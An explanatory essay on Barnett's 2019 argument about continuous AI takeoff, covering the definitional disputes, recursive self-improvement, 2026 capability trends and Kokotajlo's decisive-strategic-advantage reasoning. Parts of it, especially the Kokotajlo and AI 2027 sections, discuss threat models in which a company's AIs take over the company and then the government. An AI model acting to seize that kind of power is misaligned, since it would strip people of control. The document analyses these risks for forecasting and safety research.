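# Misconceptions about continuous takeoff: Matthew Barnett's 2019 argument and its later use

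## What did Barnett mean by "continuous takeoff"?

In discussions of AI risk, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and how the world changes during that time. Some people expect an abrupt takeoff, in which one AI system pulls far ahead of everyone else within days or weeks. Others expect AI to develop more like most technologies, with each version somewhat better than the last. Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), a short post on the forum LessWrong, explains and partly defends the second view. Barnett suspected that much of the disagreement came from misunderstanding, and he tried to correct the misreadings he met most often.

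### The dispute he was joining

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had debated AI takeoff at length in blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky predicted "foom", in which a single AI improves its own design, uses the better design to improve itself again, and quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a few, would get so far ahead of everyone else. He saw AI as an input to the whole economy, rather like electricity. He didn't expect slow change, though. Barnett points out in his follow-up, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), that Hanson believed machine intelligence could have the economy doubling on a timescale of months.

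In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped most of this vocabulary and classified takeoffs by how long AI would take to get from roughly human level to an intelligence vastly greater than all of humanity's combined. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He was interested in how much time people would have to react. In a slow takeoff, governments could respond, and people could test each slightly stronger system before building the next.

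Two pieces published a day apart in February 2018 shifted attention from how long takeoff would take to whether progress would depart from past trends. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), from Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts, looked at sudden jumps in technology generally. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Grace defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Chess programs, for example, made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five across all of technology, had found several other probable cases, and knew of no convincing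 reason to expect one near AGI. It excluded measures that start from zero, because the first scooter of a new brand would then count as infinitely many years of progress in that brand's scooters.

The other piece was *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", which he defined as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls the threshold arbitrary and complains that people tacitly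 attach other beliefs to it, such as that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier.

When Barnett wrote, the most important disagreement about takeoff was between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and it was largely about what happens before anyone builds a very powerful AI. Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse AGI would affect the world almost as much. He concluded that someone would build the worse one first, so the better one would arrive in a world already in upheaval. A commenter on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that AI good enough for 50 percent annual growth would come before AI good enough for 100 percent, probably by some years. Christiano granted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to this pattern.

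Barnett thought the strongest argument against continuous takeoff was the one about chimpanzees. Humans are closely related to chimps but vastly more successful in ways that matter here. If an almost-AGI resembles a chimp, it will be nearly useless until the last step, when everything changes at once. Christiano and AI Impacts both replied that evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will be trying hard to make their weaker systems useful. In Rob Bensinger's *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), Yudkowsky doesn't see how this answers the argument. He allows that there might be a detailed argument behind the reply, but says he can't tell whether he is imagining the right one.

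Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, whom Bensinger also quotes, disliked the word "discontinuity". For him the crux was whether most of the improvement in early AGI would come from existing systems continuing along their current curves or from new systems coming online on much steeper ones. He expected the latter, and thought a new system might sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon". That scenario would count as a discontinuity in Grace's usage. She replied that she usually meant one system doing much better than a previous system, and that jumps within a single system's training mattered to her only if they led to that.

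### The post and its five claims

LessWrong's tag page *AI Takeoff* (2024) dates the post to 8 October 2019, which fits Barnett's own mention of "late 2019" in the text. Under five headings he argues that:

- continuous progress can be fast, as it was in computer-generated pictures of faces between 2014 and 2018;
- one nation or company can still pull far ahead of the others, as countries with rifles once did;
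- believing in a continuous takeoff doesn't commit anyone to believing that brain emulations will come first;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI and so on, is compatible with it;
- whether takeoff is continuous matters a good deal for alignment, because many approaches to alignment depend on it.

Readers may take this list to include two claims that Barnett doesn't make. He says that someone might pull ahead by a big margin and use the lead strategically, but he never says that a continuous takeoff could be "unipolar", meaning that a single actor ends up dominant. He also doesn't argue that continuous progress can come as a surprise. He uses the word "surprising" only once in the post, when he remarks that the rifle went through no surprising developments.

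The claim about emulations goes back to Hanson's role in the early debate over foom. A brain emulation, or "em", would be a copy of a human brain running as software. Hanson expected ems to be the technology that sends growth soaring, and wrote a book about them. Few people were actively criticising foom at the time, so anyone who did looked like an ally of Hanson's and was associated with ems too. Barnett answers that by 2019 many people disagreed with foom without agreeing with Hanson, and he places Christiano and AI Impacts somewhere near the front of this group.

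Christiano's argument that somebody will build a worse version first applies equally well to scanned brains and to neural networks trained from scratch, and AI Impacts was counting jumps in technologies of every kind. The claim that someone can expect continuous takeoff without expecting ems first is probably the safest of the five, since one person who holds both views is enough to establish it. The old association lingers on the tag page, which lists whole brain emulation first among possible routes to a "soft" takeoff, ahead of biological enhancement and ordinary software.

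### Two conditions in one definition

Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if the development of powerful AI follows a path "roughly in line with what we would have expected" from extrapolating past progress. He then restates this as the condition that no single project suddenly creates an AI much more competent than anything before it.

Barnett chose "continuous" to avoid "slow" and "soft". He thought the number of months between AGI and superintelligence mattered less than whether individual projects break with earlier trends. Raemon's *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) later made the same complaint about "slow". It opens with Raemon's admission of having long thought that "slow takeoff" meant a takeoff that lasts longer in calendar time.

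The same scenario can fit several of these labels. Suppose world output doubles between 2040 and 2044 and doubles again during 2046, and suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in eight months of 2045, with several developers closely matched throughout. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, but Bostrom would call it moderate. By duration alone it is a hard takeoff, since the tag page's range for those is minutes to months. For Barnett it is continuous if earlier AI progress pointed to roughly this pace.

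That proviso makes his definition awkward, because staying on the past trend and having no project jump ahead are separate conditions. Suppose a measure of AI ability has long risen by 2 points a year, and one laboratory then releases a system that adds 20 points at once. On Grace's method this is a discontinuity of ten years (20 divided by 2), and it breaks both of Barnett's conditions.

Suppose instead that ten laboratories each release an improvement worth 2 points in the same year. The measure again gains 20 points and finishes the year 18 points above the trend, but no laboratory has lunged forward. Each improvement is worth only one year of past progress, so there would be no large discontinuity by Grace's method either. The year was continuous by Barnett's restatement but not by his first sentence.

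The reverse can happen too. If the measure had always stayed flat for nine years and then jumped 20 points in the tenth, another such jump on schedule would be expected from past progress, but it would still be a lunge by the project that made it.

In the 2020 follow-up, Barnett explains that he got his definition by inverting Grace's idea of a discontinuity, and that he had seen the researcher Rohin Shah use the term in a newsletter. The inversion isn't quite exact. Grace's definition is about particular advances, so its opposite is a world without outsized ones, which still allows a great many ordinary advances in a single year. Barnett's definition rules out such a year because it refers to extrapolation. His arguments, however, mostly require only that no project leaps far ahead. The rifle example depends on there having been no sudden leap in rifle design, and his case about alignment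 depends on each AI being only slightly better than the last.

### What he conceded in 2020

Barnett published *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* on 14 February 2020, four months after the original post. People he asked about the meaning of "slow" or "fast" takeoff had often given answers he didn't expect, so he collected about a dozen definitions. Some are similar to his own. Ray Kurzweil's "accelerating change", for example, also makes AI progress predictable, but it requires smooth exponential curves. The "event horizon", a point past which present models of the future stop working, is nearly the opposite of continuous takeoff. The researcher Tobias Baumann proposes measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises. Barnett also adds "no takeoff" for people who doubt that AI will ever push economic growth to something like 30 percent a year,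 because their view doesn't clearly fit either of Christiano's two terms.

In his entry on "continuous takeoff", Barnett reports that some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental", which they found more descriptive and more mathematically accurate. A commenter on the 2019 post had objected that a discontinuity in mathematics can be a trivially small jump. The commenter added that continuity concerns jumps in a function's value, whereas a fast takeoff involves sharp changes in its growth rate, and either can occur without the other.

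A curve can be continuous in the mathematical sense without being continuous in Barnett's. The curve 1/(1 + e^(−100t)), with t in years, has no jumps, but it climbs from 1 percent of its full height to 99 percent in about 34 days. If AI ability followed that curve after decades of slow progress, Barnett would not call the takeoff continuous. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* also warns that the word doesn't have its mathematical meaning here, since even a hard takeoff can be modelled as a continuous function. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity assumptions* (2022) uses the word differently from Barnett, treating a true step and a very steep slope as fundamentally different even if they look alike from a distance.

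So "gradual" is probably the more accurate word, and Barnett doesn't argue otherwise, but it has drawbacks. The commenter who preferred it could find no natural way to say "non-gradual" and often fell back on "discontinuous". "Gradual" also suggests slowness, which is the impression Barnett was trying to remove.

Barnett's other concession is more fundamental. He says that continuous takeoff "as plainly defined is in trouble" if history is a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, as Hanson thinks. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800. Someone extrapolating in 1800 from the previous century would have badly underestimated the next, so the Industrial Revolution fails the requirement that progress stay on trend. Yet no single project pulled ahead and took over all of industry, which makes the Industrial Revolution a large historical example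 of the crowded year described above.

The Industrial Revolution was a break with the past in Barnett's sense but a slow takeoff in Christiano's. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's test to estimates of world output, looking for times when output doubled in n years without ever having doubled before in 4n years. It found two, and the Industrial Revolution was not one of them. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It most likely also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, but records from that period are sparse.

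Barnett concludes from this that extrapolation depends on the reference class, the stretch of the past one chooses to project forward. AI Impacts had said much the same of its own method, which relies on judgment to decide how a trend continues. The choice of reference class can determine whether a change counts as a discontinuity. If AI one day had the world economy doubling every few months, someone projecting from the growth rates of the past seventy years would call that a discontinuity, while Hanson, looking back over the whole history from foraging to farming to industry, could say that it was about due.

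## Can progress be continuous and still be fast or surprising?

### Faces and Go

Barnett's example of fast continuous progress is generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network makes images while a competing network tries to tell them from real ones. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the pictures looked almost like photographs. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* says that no project leapt far ahead in between, and that each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power. Barnett expected GAN video to improve in the same way, and thought it would be unusual for someone to produce high-definition clips in late 2019, when he was writing.

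A commenter objected that face generation had only become a target in 2014, after which the number of GAN papers went from a few to thousands a year and computing budgets jumped. The commenter argued that researchers could have made much better faces in 2014 if anyone had already cared about the task for a while, whereas people already care about general intelligence. Barnett replied that he was using GANs as an example of something continuous that was also quick compared with a human life, not as evidence for a continuous takeoff or a model of how AGI will develop. He allowed that there might have been a discontinuity at the very start, when faces first became a target.

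That's enough to show that continuous progress can be fast, since one real case will do. But the commenter had noticed something important, which is that progress can be very quick when money and attention arrive late. The Go program AlphaGo, built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, may be a case where this produced a real jump. Asked about it under the post, Barnett said he had no data to hand, but his impression was that AlphaGo had indeed been a discontinuity. His best guess was that DeepMind had spent far more on Go than anyone else, and he expected such funding gaps to be much smaller for economically useful systems. Another commenter wasn't so sure. Few groups in 2019 were explicitly aiming at AGI and DeepMind was by far the best funded, so if AGI were much nearer than most people suspected, the same gap could appear again. (The commenter still found this implausible, because it would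 take a cliff in capability so sharp that nobody noticed it until someone had reached the top.)

It is harder to say whether AlphaGo was off trend. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whom a commenter quoted, collected earlier forecasts. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had thought a victory like AlphaGo's was about a decade away. Michael Bowling, who had worked on poker programs, said in 2015 that it would take five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was off by one year. Progress then slowed for a while, so Yamashita might well have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in 2015. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend, but not obviously ahead of a trend adjusted for DeepMind's staff and hardware. So one project did jump ahead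 of the others, which Barnett's restated definition rules out, but it may have reached that level at about the time extrapolation predicted someone would.

### A slightly weaker machine comes first

Many people expect a discontinuity because of recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

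Barnett doesn't deny that the loop exists, but he points out that someone will have an almost ultraintelligent machine before anyone has an ultraintelligent one. The ultraintelligent machine will have to compete with humanity and all its existing machines, and its advantage over them will be modest.

Christiano had made a similar argument in 2018. He expected developers to have AI that is only mediocre at improving itself before they have any that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that feedback loops don't behave like that, because a tiny difference in the loop can make an enormous difference in the output. He gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If it starts with a million neutrons and each leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, there are about 22 billion. Yudkowsky also complained that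 readers would take Christiano's "before" to mean years, when it might mean a month or an hour.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 account of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. It argues that nothing in AI corresponds to the loss of neutrons, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold. It adds that an AI that merely helps a human researcher program faster is already contributing to the self-improvement loop.

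So far the evidence favours Christiano. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If that's right, AI that is moderately good at improving AI exists, and no explosion has followed yet. But this doesn't show how long the moderate stage will last, which was Yudkowsky's point about "before". Outsiders also can't check the estimate very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October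 2026* (2026).

### Growth that is faster than exponential

Barnett expected the objection that a modest advantage can compound into a large one. He answered that economies and other systems with positive feedback loops also grow exponentially, so compounding is no argument against a continuous takeoff.

A commenter thought Barnett had misunderstood the worry about an intelligence explosion. The people who feared one had mostly been talking about growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last, while in exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. Barnett replied that anyone arguing this had understood the distinction between continuous and discontinuous takeoff, but he questioned why growth should stay faster than exponential for any sustained period. He said most systems with a feedback loop don't grow hyperbolically, meaning along a curve that goes to infinity at a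 finite date. The commenter noted that many growth curves lie between exponential and hyperbolic.

Barnett probably conceded more here than he had to, because growth can be faster than exponential without any jumps. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Ten doublings take just under 24 months. The first five take more than 23 months and multiply the measure by 32, and the last five multiply it by 32 again in about 22 days, bringing it to 1,024 times its starting value. The tenth doubling takes 17 hours. It would have taken 34 hours at the pace of the ninth, so Grace's method would count it as only 34 hours of progress.

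A forecaster who extends the first doubling expects the measure to quadruple in those 24 months, which is too low by a factor of about 250. One who notices after three doublings that the intervals are halving predicts the rest correctly, but can't tell from the trend when the pattern will break down. It must do so eventually, because otherwise there would be infinitely many doublings within 24 months.

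Under Barnett's definition, AI stays roughly on the path that past progress suggested, so someone who extrapolates the right trend won't be surprised. The public, most of whom aren't extrapolating anything, could still be surprised, as could experts who have picked the wrong curve. Even a forecaster who had predicted the last 22 days would find them bewildering to live through.

### Which measure has to be smooth?

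In 2021 Barnett commented that OpenAI's GPT language models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The writer Gwern replied that the trend was no use for predicting what GPT-3 could do, because nobody could tell from the scores alone that a model would be useful at 0.80, largely useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95.

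Yudkowsky called the appeal to such trends a "shell game" in which someone finds a smooth line underneath the abilities people care about, which jump around, and everyone is then supposed to expect those abilities to be smooth too. He readily believed that there would be smooth lines even as the world ended, but he objected that nobody knows beforehand where on the line the dangerous abilities lie. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A third-tier journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

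Christiano thought this was "totally bogus". He was happy to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, what people pay for it, and any benchmark then in use. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures, he could propose others, but Christiano was sceptical if he couldn't.

Yudkowsky seems right that a smooth line discovered afterwards proves very little. That's a reason to choose the measure early, as Christiano was offering to do, so that a prediction can turn out to be wrong. Barnett's 2019 definition concerns the development of "competent, powerful AI" but doesn't specify a measure, so anyone testing it has to pick one.

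### Calendar time and GDP

Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff might even come sooner than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, developers can use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas in a sharp one AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. If superintelligence is twenty years of research away at today's pace, and AI doubles that pace once half the work is done, the remaining half takes five years and the total is fifteen.

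Raemon holds this view only weakly, and Yudkowsky had already objected to Christiano's version of it in 2021. Yudkowsky argued that when superintelligence comes within reach depends on how intelligence works, and that people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about that too. Someone who expects a sharp takeoff might therefore expect five years rather than twenty.

Economic output can jump even while AI improves steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow quickly for years from a tiny base but barely affect total output until shortly before it dominates the economy.

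A long reply to that post, evidently by Christiano, works out when this happens in a simple case. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, raising the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1, so the total nearly doubled over those four years, from 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling, and the case would just pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

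If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output is only 33, and the total has risen by just a third over the previous four years. AI output has grown at a constant rate throughout, and anyone could have extrapolated it, but by Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff.

The reply gives a 40 to 50 percent chance of a fast takeoff by this test, up from 30 percent, almost all of it in scenarios close to the boundary. It also lists reasons to expect a gentler curve than the simple sum implies. For example, human and AI work will complement each other to some extent, and the stock of computers can't grow as quickly as the supply of AI labour. Yudkowsky thinks the lag could be worse, because regulators can hold up products for years. He has said, apparently seriously, that ordinary people may still be unable to buy self-driving cars when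 AI ends the world.

### What the 2026 trends show

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was seven months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and at the older rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR found up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

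Whether AI has stayed on trend depends on where the trend begins. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so anyone who extended the newer trend was right. The post expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't by November. The doubling time also looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less reliable.

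Another METR report from November 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

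That is a clear break in trend, at one company and on one measure. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations need to do better than this one. If gw is right, the flat period before the jump was as unusual as the jump itself.

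Broader indexes of AI capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss also leaves a lot out. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. In 2021, Yudkowsky complained about smooth lines that hide jumps in ability. Here loss shows a break that the capability indexes don't, which makes it just as hard to infer one from the other.

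Google DeepMind's figures look steadier. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the laboratory's internal capability index had kept rising at a constant rate, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment. This is evidence that progress stayed on trend, but only inside one company and on its own index. Measures of practical work can also differ enormously from benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolating METR's chart gives lengths for tasks models complete 80 percent of the time that are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around 2024 on three of its four measures.

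This evidence is of little help in judging whether a single project has jumped far ahead of the others, which is the other half of Barnett's definition. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 is a little more useful for that. When it launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, according to figures Mowshowitz collected, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard test setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent. Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the setup affected scores more than the choice of company did. The test is too new to have a past trend, but its results look more like a close contest between two companies than a large lead for one.

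The best evidence on this point comes from splitting the trend by company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, does this with Epoch AI's capability index. The field as a whole sped up in 2024, but the acceleration came from OpenAI and coincided with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's rate of improvement about doubled and then stayed roughly constant, so one company took the whole field off its old trend without a sudden jump. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same advance arriving late, which would undercut METR's view that AI research assistance explains most of Anthropic's acceleration.

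## Can one country or company gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump?

Barnett thought so, and gave the rifle as an example. Western European countries used the technology of the industrial revolution to conquer much of the world, and countries rich enough to manufacture rifles had a large advantage over those that weren't. Rifles got slightly better each decade, and as far as Barnett could tell, no sudden leap in design ever made them extremely useful.

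This is consistent with his definition of continuous takeoff, which says that no single project lunges ahead. A lunge here means a leap past every earlier project, and a country or company can gain a strategic lead over its present rivals without one. Suppose two countries start level on some measure of AI ability, and one improves by 3 points a year and the other by 2. After ten years the first is 10 points ahead, though neither has departed from its trend.

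The rifle example doesn't fully support Barnett's claim that a single nation or corporation might pull ahead. Several European states could make rifles, and they kept one another in check, so the example shows a group dominating everyone else. The group's advantage over its victims also came less from invention than from having the factories.

A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that power can be concentrated in one country without being concentrated in one AI system. Each country might have at most a couple of AI systems, with one country's much better than the rest, or every economy might use many systems of varying ability, with one country's better on average. The commenter thought the second case was closer to the industrial revolution. In that case, countries would probably trade and negotiate as well as fight, and the systems inside a conquered country would keep some influence.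 Someone replied that it was hard to see how a country could end up with only a couple of systems without a discontinuity, because AI is hard to train but easy to copy. But easy copying also makes the two cases harder to tell apart, since thousands of copies of one model might act together as a single system.

### Kokotajlo's thirty years

Barnett's post links to a longer argument that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, published on LessWrong in August 2019. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that future, he thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world, whether or not the holder tries.

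To estimate how large a lead must be to be decisive, Kokotajlo imagined wars between powers from different years. He borrowed the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have outrated the entire world of 1910 by about 400 points. He also thought that several times in the past 300 years, some country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. By these estimates, a thirty-year lead was decisive in the industrial era. If progress were 10 times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years, and if it were 100 times faster, less than four months.

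One commenter doubted the German case, arguing that the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel for the tanks. The commenter added that American forces had a technological lead of roughly thirty years in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets leads without having to out-invent the rest of the world combined. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs carried out blueprints and expertise, but Kokotajlo expected a company to keep secrets better than a whole economy can. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

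### What hoarding costs

Christiano replied in the comments that a company lets other people use its technology because they pay for it, and it uses the money to develop more. If the leading project won't sell, it will earn less than its ordinary competitors and fall behind them. If its technology makes it vastly more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products.

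Kokotajlo answered that AI companies regularly go for years without a profit. DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But he came to think the objection had some merit. In an economy growing that fast, investors who could afford the leading project one year would soon be poor compared with investors in companies that were selling products.

Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that the leader could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic now do much the same, and it doesn't keep everything secret. Anthropic said in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had stayed close partly by harvesting the outputs of American models on a large scale in order to mimic their abilities. (Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants its government to stop them.)

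Christiano's objection is much weaker against a state, which can fund a secret project by taxing the whole economy, without ever selling anything. He accepted that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually be able to win a war easily. He also expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerated.

A project's size also matters. One commenter observed that a project spending a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy, while a large country would need only a few doublings. Kokotajlo thought income was a poor guide to who can take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, and three years later he ruled it.

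### The mistake about time

Within about a year and a half, Kokotajlo had found a different mistake, which he believed none of the commenters had noticed. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. "My original argument was wrong", he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

Suppose the leading company has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year. They need three years to reach the leader's current position. If AI raises everyone's pace to 1,000 ideas a year, they need only 0.3 years. The leader still has the same 300 extra ideas, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths. To be three years ahead at the new pace, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

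Faster progress shortens the lead in years that a project needs, which is why the original argument looked plausible, but it also shortens the project's existing lead by the same proportion. At 100 ideas a year, the thirty years that Kokotajlo considered decisive come to 3,000 ideas. A company 300 ideas ahead has a tenth of that lead, whether the world is moving at the old pace or a hundred times faster. A commenter on the review suggested that a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in years. Kokotajlo said "maybe", and agreed that there was probably a better model along those lines.

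The review compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one car sets off three seconds after the other, it stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows. Public research is like a strong wind that speeds up both cars but adds little to the distance between them, so the second car takes less and less time to cover that distance. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research. He concluded that it would be almost as hard for this leader to stay three years ahead throughout a soft takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

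If companies share nothing, faster progress helps the leader. Suppose the second company follows the first company's path exactly six months later. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every three months, the ratio is 4, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 64. In all three cases, the follower is six months behind and neither company makes a sudden jump.

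Whether a modest lead becomes decisive depends mostly on how much progress is shared. Kokotajlo made a similar point in a comment below the review, saying that a widely distributed takeoff makes a decisive advantage unlikely.

But he still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during a soft takeoff would probably be decisive, and that leads of that length were already fairly common. He also thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He had always pictured a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery rather than war, usually after the company's own AIs had taken over the company. If that's possible, Christiano's distinction between companies and states is less reassuring than it seems.

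### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo returned to the question in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario published that April. In its faster ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI better than the best human programmers in March 2027, one better than the best human AI researchers by August, and superintelligence by December.

This takeoff is extremely fast, but it doesn't depend on one enormous leap. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI. Their central guesses for the three steps were about 4, 19 and 95 years. They then estimated that AI would speed up the work 5 times at the first milestone, rising to 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times. Their simulation raises the speed-up gradually between milestones, so each system helps to build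 a somewhat better one. Because the method assumes this gradual increase, the forecast shows how a fast takeoff could happen without a leap but isn't evidence that a real one would happen that way. The guesses are also very rough, with an 80 percent range for the last step that runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

OpenBrain's rivals start 3 to 9 months behind it. In July 2027 the other American companies release AIs that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so they are still about six months behind. Over the same period, OpenBrain has gone from making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI to making it 10 times as fast. By the reasoning in Kokotajlo's review, a lead can survive that much acceleration only if little of the new progress is shared. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, so the scenario is close to the case of the two cars without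 wind. But it is a strong assumption that little of OpenBrain's progress reaches its rivals, because in the same story its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies.

The Chinese company in the scenario, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. It steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by August 2027 it is only two months behind. At that point DeepCent's AIs make research 10 times faster and OpenBrain's make it 25 times faster, and the scenario describes the gap as "more likely to lengthen than shorten". The two speeds alone don't show that, because OpenBrain reached 10 times in June, so DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months earlier. Computing power is a better reason to expect a wider gap. OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, all of China has 10 percent, and the United States is tightening its limits on chip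 exports. Even so, DeepCent is still two months behind in October.

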